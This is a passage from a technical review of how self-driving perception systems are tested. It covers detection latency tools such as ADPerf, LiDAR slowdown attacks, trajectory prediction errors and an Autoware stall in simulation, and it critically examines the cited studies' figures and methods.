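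A tester could check the dismissed failures by sampling, but a small sample could miss many dangerous ones. If experts inspected 300 of the 48,000 IoU failures that the lane oracle had passed and found none of them dangerous, up to 1% of the 48,000 could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. That would be 480 failures, more than the 342 the oracle found. To compare the oracle with other rules more fairly, a tester could give experts several lists of 342 failures, such as those the oracle chose, those with the lowest IoU and those nearest the car, without saying how each list was chosen. The best rule is the one whose list contains the most failures that the experts call dangerous.

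Other researchers have begun to make similar checks. *AutoMT* (2025), which tests whole driving systems against traffic rules, counts every violated relation as a sign of unsafe behaviour, then uses a study with human participants to check whether people agree. Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compare how well two measures capture a detector's safety. One of them, Planning KL divergence, measures how much a planner's output changes when it receives the detected obstacles instead of the true ones. A measure like this could catch the car that is 3 m further away than it seems, provided the planner reacts to the difference as a real car's planner would.

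Danger also depends on how often an error occurs, which a lane oracle doesn't measure. *How Do We Fail* (2022) instead searches simulated bad weather for the most probable disturbances that make a perception system fail. It found more probable failures, with smaller disturbances, than the methods it was compared with. A developer with time to repair only a few errors would want both the oracle's result and the error's likelihood, since a rare shift out of the lane may deserve less attention than a common misjudgement of the distance to the car ahead.

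## Noise, added obstacles and moved obstacles as tests of speed: ADPerf

The tests described so far measure the accuracy of a detector's boxes but not the time it takes to produce them. ADPerf (Pham and colleagues, 2025) edits nuScenes scans to find out what slows a detector down. It uses the three basic edits: noise, an added obstacle and a moved obstacle. Adding obstacles slowed CenterPoint by an average of 11.5 ms, the largest slowdown. Most of the other effects were much smaller, and some are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in computing time.

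### When a correct box arrives too late

*Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) points out that the world around the car has changed by the time an algorithm finishes processing a scene. Suppose a detector needs 100 ms to put a perfect box around a car that is 3.9 m long and driving at 50 km/h. In that time the car moves 1.39 m. The IoU between the box and the car's new position is (3.9 − 1.39) / (3.9 + 1.39), or 0.47, so the car would count as missed under KITTI's 70% rule. The overlap falls below 70% after 50 ms.

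Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, built this delay into a score, latency-aware average precision. They move each annotated obstacle to where it should be when the calculation ends:

new position = old position + velocity × latency.

The software may also move the detected box forward using the detector's estimate of the obstacle's velocity, which recovers part of the loss. When Tanaka and colleagues delayed perfect boxes, ordinary average precision stayed at 100, but the latency-aware score fell to 94.3 with a 100 ms delay and to 78.2 with a 500 ms delay.

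The latency-aware score can reverse a ranking. On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR, has a higher mean average precision than TransFusion-L, which uses only LiDAR (68.4 against 64.3). But BEVFusion took 119 ms on the test computer, while TransFusion-L took 80 ms. BEVFusion's latency-aware score was therefore lower (49.2 against 53.6). Giving a detector more data can also raise its ordinary score but lower its latency-aware score. Merging nine successive scans instead of using one raised CenterPoint's ordinary score from 46.7 to 56.3 but increased the latency from 31 to 99 ms, and the latency-aware score was highest with three scans.

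### How candidate boxes cost time

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *SlowLiDAR*, divide a detector's work into three stages. Sorting the points into cells takes time in proportion to the number of points. The neural network generally does the same amount of arithmetic for every scan. The final stage reduces many candidate boxes to one per obstacle, and its running time can vary greatly:

1. The software discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold.
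2. It sorts the others by confidence and keeps at most a fixed number of them.
3. It accepts the most confident box, calculates that box's IoU with all the others, and deletes those that overlap it too much.
4. It repeats step 3 with the boxes that remain.

The number of comparisons depends on how many candidates there are and where they are. If 100 candidates are clustered around one car, the software makes 99 comparisons and deletes all but one box. If no two of them overlap, it makes 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons. Doubling the number of non-overlapping candidates to 200 roughly quadruples the comparisons to 19,900.

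This stage can still take a tiny part of the total time. Lang and colleagues measured 0.1 ms for it in PointPillars, out of 16.2 ms for the whole detector, so quadrupling its work would have added only 0.3 ms. They used only the roughly 10% of each KITTI scan that the camera also covers, and warned that a full scan would take considerably longer.

The network's design also affects how much its running time varies. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that in networks that first propose candidates and then refine them, the number of candidates correlated with the time spent on the final stage at more than 0.89. Networks without a separate proposal step varied little in running time because they always output the same number of candidates. PointPillars also works in one step, but the number of its candidates above the confidence threshold still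 varies from scan to scan.

### Measurements in Apollo and Autoware

Before building ADPerf, Pham and colleagues timed two open-source driving systems, Apollo 7 and Autoware, on a computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. They replayed nuScenes recordings through Apollo and connected Autoware to the driving simulator AWSIM.

In a sample of ten nuScenes scenes, Apollo took an average of 116 ms to detect obstacles in a LiDAR scan, 8 ms to detect them in a camera image, and 4 ms to combine the results. The nuScenes scanner delivers a scan every 50 ms. When Apollo finishes one scan, it takes the newest one waiting and drops any in between. It dropped 52.7% of the scans, which is close to the 57% that a detector would have to drop if it needed 116 ms per scan and could process only 8.6 of the 20 scans arriving each second.

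The nuScenes rate is twice Apollo's default of ten scans a second. At the default rate, the same speed would mean dropping about 15%.

Apollo was slower on scans with more detected obstacles. A straight line fitted to the measurements from nearly 300,000 scans gives

latency = 100.79 ms + 0.79 ms × number of detections.

Ten more obstacles are therefore associated with about 8 ms more latency, but most of the latency does not depend on the number of obstacles. The linear fit gives 101 ms for an empty street, slightly over the 100 ms available per scan even at ten scans a second. A curved fit gives about 95 ms for scans with fewer than five detections.

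The correlation doesn't prove that the extra boxes cause the extra time, because scans of busy streets also differ in other ways. It also provides little evidence about very crowded scenes, since fewer than 0.3% of the scans had more than 50 detections. Adding obstacles to existing scans addresses both problems, because the rest of the street stays the same and the tester controls how crowded it becomes.

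Autoware detects obstacles using only LiDAR. Pham and colleagues report a mean latency of 128.1 ms (7.8 scans a second), with 6.8% of scans dropped.

### Autoware's figures do not fit together

The AWSIM simulator delivers ten LiDAR scans a second, according to its documentation from TIER IV, a self-driving software company. A detector that processes 7.8 scans a second should drop 22% of the scans, more than three times the reported share.

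One possible cause is that Pham and colleagues recorded the time from one cycle to the next, including any wait for a new scan, instead of the processing time alone. They read the latency from an Autoware output whose name, "cyclic_time_ms", suggests this meaning. Autoware Foundation's *lidar centerpoint* lists it separately from "processing_time_ms". If so, a detector that finished every scan in 20 ms would still show 100 ms when scans arrive ten times a second. For scans with fewer than five detections, Pham and colleagues report a rate of 9.7 a second, which corresponds to 103 ms, almost exactly the interval between scans.

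Another measurement suggests that the detector takes less than 128 ms. Autoware runs CenterPoint with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained networks. Tanaka and colleagues measured 10 ms for CenterPoint with TensorRT on the same model of graphics card. Their version of the network may differ from Autoware's, and a simulator running on the same computer would slow the detector down, but these are unlikely to explain a nearly thirteenfold difference.

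This reading doesn't fully explain the 6.8%, because cycles of 128 ms still mean only 7.8 scans a second. The figures would agree if the simulator had run slowly and delivered about 8.4 scans a second, since 7.8 is about 6.8% less than 8.4. Pham and colleagues do not report how many scans arrived. Until someone repeats the test with the processing time, the 128 ms is weak evidence that Autoware's detector is too slow.

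### The queueing model

Pham and colleagues also simulated both systems as networks of queues. Scans arrive at a module at rate λ, and the module can process them at rate μ. If λ is smaller than μ, the module is busy a fraction λ/μ of the time. If λ is larger, the queue keeps growing.

| Simulated case | λ (scans/s) | μ (scans/s) | λ/μ | Average number of scans at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
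| Apollo, nuScenes rate | 20 | 8.5 | 2.35 | 574,828 |
| Apollo, default rate | 10 | 8.5 | 1.18 | 74,995 |
| Apollo, fewer than five detections | 10 | 10.5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Autoware | 10 | 7.8 | 1.28 | 1,096,202 |

At the nuScenes rate, Apollo's LiDAR detector was busy all the time, its camera detector 19% of the time and its fusion module 6%. Pham and colleagues conclude that LiDAR detection is the bottleneck. Apollo's fusion module waits for a LiDAR result before it adds data from other sensors, so when Apollo drops a scan, the matching camera detections go unused.

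The conclusion is sound for Apollo, but comparing 116 ms with 8 ms and 4 ms is enough to reach it. For Autoware, the conclusion depends on the doubtful 128 ms figure. The enormous queues would not occur in a car. Apollo keeps only the newest waiting scan, but the simulation software could not apply that limit, so the queues grew for as long as the simulation ran.

With fewer than five detections, the detector is fast enough on average, but the model still predicts a queue because it assumes that processing times vary widely. Pham and colleagues use an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long times are both common. When the times between arrivals are also exponential, the average number of scans at the module is U / (1 − U), where U is λ/μ. With U = 0.952, this gives 20, the simulated value.

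Apollo's real processing times are much more regular. Between 71% and 79% of them lay within 20 ms of the median, compared with only about 17% for an exponential distribution with the same mean. If every scan took 95 ms and a new one arrived every 100 ms, no scan would wait. The model therefore exaggerates the problem on nearly empty streets.

### ADPerf's three operators

ADPerf's three operators edit annotated obstacles to make the detector produce more candidate boxes. Pham and colleagues chose nuScenes because they needed annotations that cover whole sequences to study dropped scans.

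The noise operator adds points just outside an obstacle's box, to its left or right. They go into a strip as long as the obstacle and 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m wide. If the obstacle has n_obs points and a width w, a strip of width d receives

n_noise = n_obs × d / w

points. For a car with 698 points and a width of 1.73 m, a strip of 0.1 m gets 698 × 0.1 / 1.73 = 40 points, and a strip of 0.5 m gets 202. ADPerf creates them by copying points that the scanner recorded inside the strip and shifting each copy by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The formula prevents the noise from becoming thinner as the strip gets wider. The added points amount to at most about 2% of a nuScenes scan.

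Pham and colleagues expected the noise to make obstacles seem larger, so that the detector would propose more boxes around them. The effect will probably be weak, for two reasons. The strip beside a car contains mostly road, so many of the copies will lie close to the asphalt instead of making the car seem wider. Any new boxes will also tend to overlap the existing ones, and the filtering stage can delete overlapping boxes in a single round. Liu and colleagues designed their attack to spread the proposed boxes apart for this reason.

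To add an obstacle, ADPerf copies one from the same scan and places the copy about 3 m to the side. This leaves a gap of about 1.3 m between two cars that are each 1.73 m wide. Pham and colleagues kept the copies close to the originals so that the scanner would have scanned both from nearly the same angle.

To move obstacles, ADPerf calculates the centre of mass of all the obstacle points in the scan and shifts the obstacles sideways towards it by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m. This was meant to bring obstacles so close together that the detector would have difficulty counting them. But only cars on opposite sides of the centre get closer to each other, by 1 m at most. Cars on the same side move in the same direction, so the distance between them doesn't change.

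A speed test largely avoids the oracle problem, because testers can tell that a detector was late without knowing the correct boxes. But the same calculation rarely takes exactly the same time twice, so Pham and colleagues ran each edited version through the detector five times.

### Estimating which scans a car would drop

Pham and colleagues ran the detectors in OpenPCDet, a research toolbox that processes every scan, however long it takes. Their tool therefore has to estimate afterwards which scans a car would have dropped. At 20 scans a second, each scan has a budget of 50 ms, and its delay is whatever it takes beyond that:

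delay = max(0, latency − 50 ms).

ADPerf keeps a running total of the delays and resets it at the start of each scene. For each scan, if the total has reached a threshold, ADPerf marks the scan as dropped and subtracts the threshold from the total. Otherwise, it counts the scan as processed and adds the scan's delay to the total.

The paper does not state the threshold. The example below uses 50 ms, the interval between scans. Every scan takes 90 ms to process, so each processed scan adds 40 ms.

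| Scan | Total before (ms) | Result | Total after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Processed | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | Processed | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | Dropped | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | Processed | 70 |
| 5 | 70 | Dropped | 20 |

ADPerf next drops scans 7 and 9, after which the total returns to zero and the pattern repeats. It therefore drops four of every nine scans, or 44%. This is the correct share, because a detector that needs 90 ms per scan can process only five ninths of the scans when one arrives every 50 ms.

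The rule is less accurate when latencies vary around the budget, because a fast scan never reduces the total. If a detector alternates between 40 ms and 60 ms, each slow scan adds 10 ms, and ADPerf soon drops about one scan in ten. A real system would drop none, because it would start each fast scan 10 ms late, finish it in 40 ms and be ready just as the next one arrived. CenterPoint's latencies were close to 50 ms in these tests, so the rule may have overestimated how many scans the detector would lose.

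### What the edits did to latency

Pham and colleagues tested a version of PointPillars to represent Apollo and a version of CenterPoint to represent Autoware. PointPillars had median latencies of 88 to 95 ms, and CenterPoint's were 41 ms lower on average. PointPillars was slower even though it produced 84 fewer raw detections per scan, so the number of detections can't explain the difference.

The table's last column gives the effect size r from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each edited scan with its original. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 a medium one and 0.5 a large one.

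| Edit | Detector | Mean latency | Dropped scans (percentage points) | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | PointPillars | Up to +6.2 ms | Up to +3.75 | 0.12 at 0.3 m, 0.20 at 0.5 m |
| Noise | CenterPoint | Up to +3.9 ms | Up to +2 | 0.19 at 0.3 m, 0.12 at 0.5 m |
| Added obstacles | PointPillars | −0.4 ms | +0.25 | Not significant |
| Added obstacles | CenterPoint | +11.5 ms | About +9, to 16.25% | 0.48 |
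| Obstacles moved 0.5 m | PointPillars | Not stated | −4.25 | Not significant |
| Obstacles moved 0.5 m | CenterPoint | Higher, amount not stated | −3.5 | 0.15 |

Noise in the narrowest strip, 0.1 m, had no significant effect on either detector.

Only the slowdown of CenterPoint by added obstacles was more than a small effect. Pham and colleagues measured effect size with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random edited scan takes longer than a random original minus the chance of the reverse. For CenterPoint with added obstacles it was 0.35, so the edited scan took longer in about 68% of such pairs. For the significant noise and movement tests it was at most 0.16, or 58% of pairs, which is close to the 50% expected if the edit had no effect.

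PointPillars, by contrast, did not slow down when the scans contained more obstacles. Apollo's detector, which is also based on PointPillars, was slower on scans with more detections. Something else about busy streets may therefore have caused part of that correlation. However, the two versions of PointPillars differ, and the added obstacles increased detections less for PointPillars than for CenterPoint.

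### How much could be chance

All the reported changes in dropped scans are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which suggests a sample of about 400 scans. The effect size of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.02 also implies between 300 and 500 scans. If the sample was 400 scans, PointPillars dropped at most 15 more scans when noise was added and 17 fewer when obstacles were moved.

There is no obvious reason why moving obstacles by half a metre should make PointPillars faster, so the 17 saved scans may be due to chance. If they are, the 15 lost ones could be too. The latencies are somewhat better evidence that noise slows PointPillars down, because the effect grows steadily with the width of the strip. For CenterPoint, however, the effect was weaker at 0.5 m than at 0.3 m.

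A significant difference in processing time may also not be caused by the edit. If the graphics card ran slightly slower throughout one set of measurements, perhaps because it was warmer, nearly every scan in that set would take longer to process than its counterpart, and the Wilcoxon test would report a significant difference. Five repetitions reduce this risk if they alternate between edited and original scans, but Pham and colleagues don't describe the order. As with the earlier accuracy tests, comparing two runs of the unedited scans would show how large such differences are.

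When obstacles were moved, CenterPoint's latency rose significantly (p < 0.001), but its share of dropped scans fell by 3.5 percentage points. Pham and colleagues describe CenterPoint as strongly resistant to this edit. Latency can rise while dropped scans fall because the rule for dropped scans counts only time beyond 50 ms. For example, if two scans take 40 and 70 ms before the edit and 48 and 64 ms after it, the mean rises from 55 to 56 ms, but the total time beyond 50 ms falls from 20 to 14 ms. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether this is what happened.

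### Copied obstacles in a speed test

ADPerf pastes an obstacle's points unchanged instead of casting new rays as MultiTest does, so its copies can have the wrong density and missing sides. The effect is small for a car 20 m straight ahead, because moving it 3 m to the side changes the viewing angle by less than 9 degrees and the distance by about 1%. For a car 5 m ahead, the same move changes the angle by 31 degrees. A car 5 m to the side of the sensor should keep about 39% of its points when it moves out to 8 m.

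Pham and colleagues also don't describe deleting the points that a new obstacle would hide. Without that step, a pasted car increases the total number of points, and the detector needs more time to sort them into cells. The error should be small, because even a car with 698 points adds only 2% to a nuScenes scan of about 34,000 points.

A larger uncertainty is whether the detector recognises the copies. If it misses many of them, it produces fewer candidates than it would for real cars, and the test underestimates the slowdown. If the odd shapes and the points behind them lead to extra candidates, the test overestimates it. Pham and colleagues could have checked this by comparing candidate counts around the copies and the originals.

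### SlowLiDAR, an optimised attack

With SlowLiDAR's optimised edits, Liu and colleagues increased PointPillars' candidates more than 160-fold and roughly quadrupled its running time, a far larger slowdown than any from ADPerf's simple random edits. The number of added points explains little of this difference, because SlowLiDAR's point-adding version can add at most 3% of the scan, not much more than ADPerf's 2%.

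The attack supports one of ADPerf's premises. It made PointPillars' filtering stage take nearly ten times as long. If that stage caused the whole slowdown, it must have made up about a third of the normal running time, compared with less than 1% in the measurements by Lang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues cite OpenPCDet, the toolbox ADPerf also uses, for their PointPillars code, so extra candidates may take substantial time to filter in that code even though they take almost none in the original version.

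Large slowdowns seem to require knowledge of the network. Scans optimised against VoxelNet increased the number of candidates from PointPillars only about fourfold. Attacks designed to cause wrong detections increased its running time by about 1%. An attacker can do little to slow PointRCNN, because it always generates thousands of candidates and then keeps only a small, fixed number.

Systems that share data between cars may be more exposed to attacks that slow them down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes CP-FREEZER, an attack that sends manipulated messages from one vehicle to another. It increased the processing time per scan more than 90-fold, to over three seconds.

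### One graphics card

Pham and colleagues measured every latency on one computer, and the choice of computer and software can matter far more than the edits. Tanaka and colleagues ran CenterPoint on two graphics cards, with the research software PyTorch and with TensorRT:

| Graphics card | PyTorch | TensorRT |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 Ti | 197 ms | 33 ms |
| RTX 3090 | 80 ms | 10 ms |

Changing the software on the RTX 3090 saves 70 ms, about six times the largest slowdown that ADPerf caused. A detector that normally takes 10 ms could slow down by the full 11.5 ms and still finish within the 50 ms budget, without dropping a scan. TensorRT also restored BEVFusion's lead over TransFusion-L in latency-aware average precision, 68.0 to 64.3.

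Even which of the two detectors in the ADPerf tests is faster depends on the version. Tanaka and colleagues measured 34 ms for PointPillars and 80 ms for CenterPoint on an RTX 3090, whereas PointPillars was 41 ms slower than CenterPoint in the tests by Pham and colleagues. Pham and colleagues recommend choosing a detector according to the scenes it will process, because PointPillars handles crowded scenes better and CenterPoint handles noise better. That advice applies to the two versions they tested, and a developer would have to repeat the comparison for any other.

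Lang and colleagues warned in 2018 that self-driving cars might use embedded processors with less computing power than the desktop graphics cards used in published tests. The detector may also have to share that processor with the software for cameras, prediction and planning, so ADPerf is most useful when run on the car's own computer with all its other software running.

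## From detection errors to driving errors: trajectory prediction and a stopped car

A misplaced or late box changes how a car drives only if the error persists through several further steps. A tracker links the boxes from successive scans, a predictor forecasts where each obstacle will go, and a planner chooses the car's own path and speed. Each step can correct or enlarge the error. The planner revises its path continually. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this re-planning can compensate for errors, an effect that a test of the detector alone can't show.

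Pham and colleagues extended the tests in both SORBET and ADPerf beyond the detector. They gave trajectory predictors inputs with misplaced boxes or dropped scans, and most of the forecasts barely changed. They also ran Autoware in a simulator, where the car stopped permanently after they added four vehicles, though the stop has more than one possible explanation.

### How a history absorbs or magnifies an error

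A trajectory predictor forecasts an obstacle's path over the next few seconds from its positions over the last few. Many predictors also use the obstacle's heading and speed, or a map.

A steady position error can do less harm to a forecast than an occasional one. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed and the predictor has its last eight positions, taken 0.1 s apart. The newest is wrong by 0.3 m along the road. A predictor that calculates speed from the last two positions gets it wrong by 3 m/s, and its forecast for one second ahead is off by 3.3 m. If it fits a straight line through all eight positions, the forecast is off by 0.38 m. If all eight positions are wrong by the same 0.3 m, both methods find the right speed and their forecasts are off by 0.3 m.

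A dropped scan leaves a gap, which the software may fill by repeating the previous position. For a car moving at 10 m/s, this puts the newest position 1 m too far back. The two-position method then calculates a speed of zero, as if the car had stopped, and its predicted position is off by 11 m after one second. The straight-line prediction is off by 1.25 m. Software that keeps the correct time of each position could leave the gap empty and avoid the error.

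Losing an obstacle's whole history is worse, because if the tracker drops the obstacle and later treats it as new, the predictor has almost no past positions to use. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification.

According to *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025), slow detection also makes the gaps between scans irregular, which makes networks trained on evenly spaced scans less accurate.

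### Feeding displaced boxes to two predictors

KITTI's separate scans contain no histories of obstacles' movements, so Pham and colleagues applied the errors found with SORBET to other data. From Apollo's results on the edited scans, they selected 13 displacements of boxes within 10 m of the car, ranging from ordinary to extreme. They then shifted obstacles' true positions by these displacements, either in every scan or in every third one.

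They tested Trajectron++, an academic trajectory predictor from 2020, on obstacles from 150 nuScenes scenes, and Apollo's own predictor on a car from the LGSVL driving simulator. In both cases they compared the path forecast from shifted obstacle positions with the path forecast from unshifted ones. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the two paths averaged over their length, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their endpoints.

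Ordinary displacements had little effect on Trajectron++'s forecasts. In the average case, shifting every position moved the forecast by about the size of the shift, less than 0.1 m, and shifting every third position moved it by less than 0.16 m. Even among the 1% of forecasts that changed most, the error usually stayed below 0.3 m. A car 1.6 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side, so these forecasts still placed it in its lane.

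In the worst example, a car's forecast path was on the pavement. This example came from the most extreme displacement, 5.9 m in one direction and 3.2 m in the other. SORBET measured displacements only for boxes with an IoU of at least 0.25 with their annotated obstacle, and an ordinary car's box could not meet that condition both before and after such a shift. So the displacement probably came from a much longer vehicle or a mismatched box.

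Repeating a single old position caused much larger prediction errors than the ordinary displacements did. The average ADE was 1.82 m in one horizontal direction and 0.97 m in the other, and in the top 1% the final errors reached 9.8 m and 8.4 m. The time between annotated scans may explain much of this. nuScenes annotates only two scans a second, so if Pham and colleagues used those positions, each repetition removed half a second of movement. At 10 m/s that is 5 m, whereas a car that scans ten times a second and misses one scan would miss only 1 m of movement.

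### Apollo's errors along the road

Apollo's predictor reacted much more strongly, mostly along the direction of travel. The table compares six of the displacements, with errors given as FDE along the road in metres.

| Displacement: sideways, along the road (m) | Trajectron++, top 1%, every third position | Apollo, average, every third position | Apollo, average, every position |
|---|---|---|---|
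| 0.00, −0.02 | 0.07 | 6.36 | 7.19 |
| −0.06, +0.02 | 0.19 | 7.65 | 21.79 |
| −0.10, −0.04 | 0.21 | 11.77 | 18.00 |
| −0.03, −0.09 | 0.21 | 19.10 | 7.53 |
| −0.34, −0.58 | 0.77 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| −5.90, −3.16 | 4.52 | 15.33 | 0.36 |

Sideways, Apollo's average final error stayed below 1.2 m for all but the most extreme displacements.

The errors along the road don't grow with the displacement. Shifting every position by about 6 cm moved the end of the predicted path by almost 22 m, while shifting every position by more than 6 m moved it by only 36 cm. A constant shift leaves the car's speed unchanged, so it should have moved the predicted path by about the same distance as the shift, as it did for Trajectron++. An error of 22 m after five seconds would correspond to a speed error of 4.4 m/s.

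One possible cause is that Apollo chooses among ten prediction models according to the type of obstacle and the situation, including whether the obstacle is in the car's own lane. A small shift could change that choice and produce a quite different path. Another possible cause is ordinary variation between simulation runs. Pham and colleagues ran each condition twenty times, including the unshifted one, because the simulator was unstable. But they report the unshifted result only as zero, without its spread, so the table doesn't show how far two unshifted runs differ. Their software also intercepted each position before it reached the predictor. They acknowledge that this step can cause delays, but found no effect on the timing of predictions.

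Pham and colleagues remark that the changed path deviates very little in most observed cases. This seems to conflict with their averages, since the ADE along the road exceeds 1 m in 23 of the 26 conditions. A few runs with very large errors could explain both. For example, if sixteen of twenty paths are unchanged and four are off by 20 m, the average is 4 m. Medians, or a plot of all twenty runs, would show whether this happened.

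The experiment also covers only one situation, in which the simulated car drives alongside the self-driving car in a parallel lane for ten seconds. The errors are for Apollo's first forecast, made after 0.8 s from seven or eight positions. Later forecasts use more past positions, and each replaces the one before. Pham and colleagues accept that a wrong forecast may not affect the driving, because predictions and plans change so often. They set out to monitor Apollo's planner in the worst cases, but do not report how many unnecessary stops or changed paths there were.

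### Feeding dropped scans to Trajectron++

In ADPerf, Pham and colleagues used Trajectron++ again to measure the effect of slow detection. When their rule marked a scan as dropped, they replaced each obstacle's position with its previous one. They also shifted the remaining positions by the displacements measured on the edited scans, so the results reflect both late and misplaced boxes.

With PointPillars as the detector, noise beside the obstacles raised the ADE by up to 0.24 m and the FDE by up to 0.34 m. Added obstacles raised the FDE by 0.12 m. With CenterPoint, which was faster and lost fewer scans, the largest increases were 0.06 m and 0.03 m, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

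Pham and colleagues say the errors were small partly because the detector never failed on more than two scans in a row. A predictor can bridge such short gaps much more easily than one long gap.

It is less clear how much the edits contributed. PointPillars took about 90 ms per scan but had only 50 ms, so it would have dropped many scans even without edits, and Pham and colleagues describe comparing its forecasts with those made when no scans are dropped. The changes in its forecasts were significant for every edit except the widest strip of noise, which affected its latency most clearly. If the extra latency had caused the errors, that edit should have been among the most likely to produce significant changes.

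Only 18.5% of the cars in the scenes were moving. Parked cars stay in the same position, so they would dilute an average error calculated over all obstacles. Pham and colleagues calculated the errors from moving obstacles only, which avoids the dilution but leaves a smaller and less varied sample.

The two experiments with Trajectron++ are also hard to reconcile. Repeating one position moved the average forecast by a metre or more in the first experiment, but repeating positions throughout the scenes moved it by a quarter of a metre in the second. Pham and colleagues don't discuss the difference, but the effect may depend on which position the software repeats, since an error in the newest position usually matters more than one in the middle of the history.

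### The car that stopped in Autoware

For their last experiment, Pham and colleagues returned to Autoware and the AWSIM simulator. The self-driving car had to travel 60 m and change lanes to reach its destination, with eight vehicles moving in the same direction in the adjacent lanes. It arrived after 30 seconds. When they added four more vehicles in the adjacent lane, the way ADPerf adds obstacles, the car stopped indefinitely and did not change lanes, even when it was safe to.

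The share of scans that took more than 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, while the accuracy of detection stayed about the same. Pham and colleagues explain the stop as a chain of events:

1. Autoware drops more scans because detection is slow.
2. The tracker deletes some obstacles because it has received no detection of them for over a second.
3. When such an obstacle reappears, the tracker treats it as new, without earlier positions.
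4. The predictor forecasts a poor path for it.
5. The obstacle's next detected position doesn't match the forecast, so the planner has to start again.
6. Frequent replanning takes so much computing time that the car freezes.

The second step is the hardest to accept because, at ten scans a second, it requires an obstacle to be missing from about ten scans in a row. If each scan independently had a 23% chance of being slow, the chance of ten given consecutive scans all being slow would be about four in ten million. Slow scans cluster in heavy traffic, but they would have to cluster very strongly to produce such a run, and on nuScenes Pham and colleagues never found more than two losses in a row.

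How the software handles a slow scan also matters. Apollo skips only the scans that arrive while the detector is busy, so a one-second gap in detection requires a single scan to take about a second to process. Pham and colleagues found no such general rule for Autoware, only a timer that has to be tuned to the sensor.

A simpler explanation for lost obstacles is that the added vehicles can block the LiDAR's view of the cars behind them for several seconds. The added vehicles also leave fewer gaps for a lane change and give the predictor and planner more to calculate. The slower detection may also have an indirect cause, since the simulator has to draw four more vehicles and may compete with the detector for the same graphics card.

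A fault in the predictor could also hold a car back without any detection error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes a real bug in Apollo that made the predictor forecast that a nearly stationary vehicle ahead would move. The self-driving car stayed behind that vehicle instead of overtaking, although there was enough room.

### Separating slow detection from denser traffic

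Pham and colleagues changed the traffic and the speed of detection together. Two further runs would separate them:

| Traffic | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight vehicles | Normal speed | The car arrives |
| Eight vehicles | Slowed artificially, until 23% of scans exceed 100 ms | A stop would show that slow detection is enough |
| Twelve vehicles | Simulator pauses until the detector finishes each scan | A stop would show that slow detection is not needed |
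| Twelve vehicles | Normal speed | The car stops |

If the car arrives in both of the new runs, the stop requires both slow detection and dense traffic. Each version needs many repetitions to allow for variation between runs. Pham and colleagues report similar outcomes in other scenarios, but they describe only this one and don't say how many runs they did.

A tester could also check each step separately. The tracker's log would show which obstacles lost their history and for how long. *MoDitector* (2025) proposes comparing the predictor's forecast with a reference path that includes the detector's errors. This separates the predictor's own errors from those caused by the detector.

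Late scans can also affect the car by disrupting localization, because Autoware uses LiDAR to estimate the car's position. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delayed but otherwise valid scans made that estimate drift until the simulated car hit the kerb.

### Simulations that change only the detections

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) altered only the list of vehicles that a simulated car detected, not the traffic itself. The car had to cross a one-way street through a stream of five vehicles. The study ran 8,695 crossings without added errors and 9,661 in which the software could delay, remove, invent or displace detections.

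A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect on the odds of a collision, while a delay of 0.58 s tripled them. Missed vehicles raised the odds about fivefold. The largest average slowdown that ADPerf caused was 11.5 ms, one twenty-fifth of the shorter delay. If this result holds in other situations, such a slowdown would rarely cause a collision directly, although it could still matter in a system already close to its limit.

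The effect of an error also depended on which vehicle in the stream it involved. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle raised the odds of a collision sixfold, but doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that the errors brought the car closer to other vehicles. In half of the altered runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether the software applied the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, about 18% of these runs had the error, yet the mean distance over all of them fell by 1.73 m. For the errors alone to explain this, the distance in the affected runs would have to fall by 9.5 m, which is more than the normal distance of 8.62 m, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more credible because the odds of a collision rose steadily with the probability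 of an error, but they come from a single junction and a simple controller that only looks for a gap in the traffic.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested what happens when a car stops detecting an obstacle and then detects it again. In simulated motorway driving, they removed the vehicle ahead from the detections for more than 0.4 s. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 s late. Of these runs, 27.3% ended in a collision, compared with none of the runs without the error.

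This supports the idea that a lost history is dangerous, but the car braked late instead of stopping permanently. The figures are also inconsistent, because the emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 s away, yet it acted in 6.1% of the normal runs, where the shortest time to collision was 1.6 s.

### From faulty scans to the behaviour of a whole car

Both of those studies altered the detector's output. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues instead altered the simulated scans and camera images, then let Apollo drive with them. They modelled eight LiDAR faults, including a tilted or displaced sensor, missing beams, and rain or snow on the sensor's surface.

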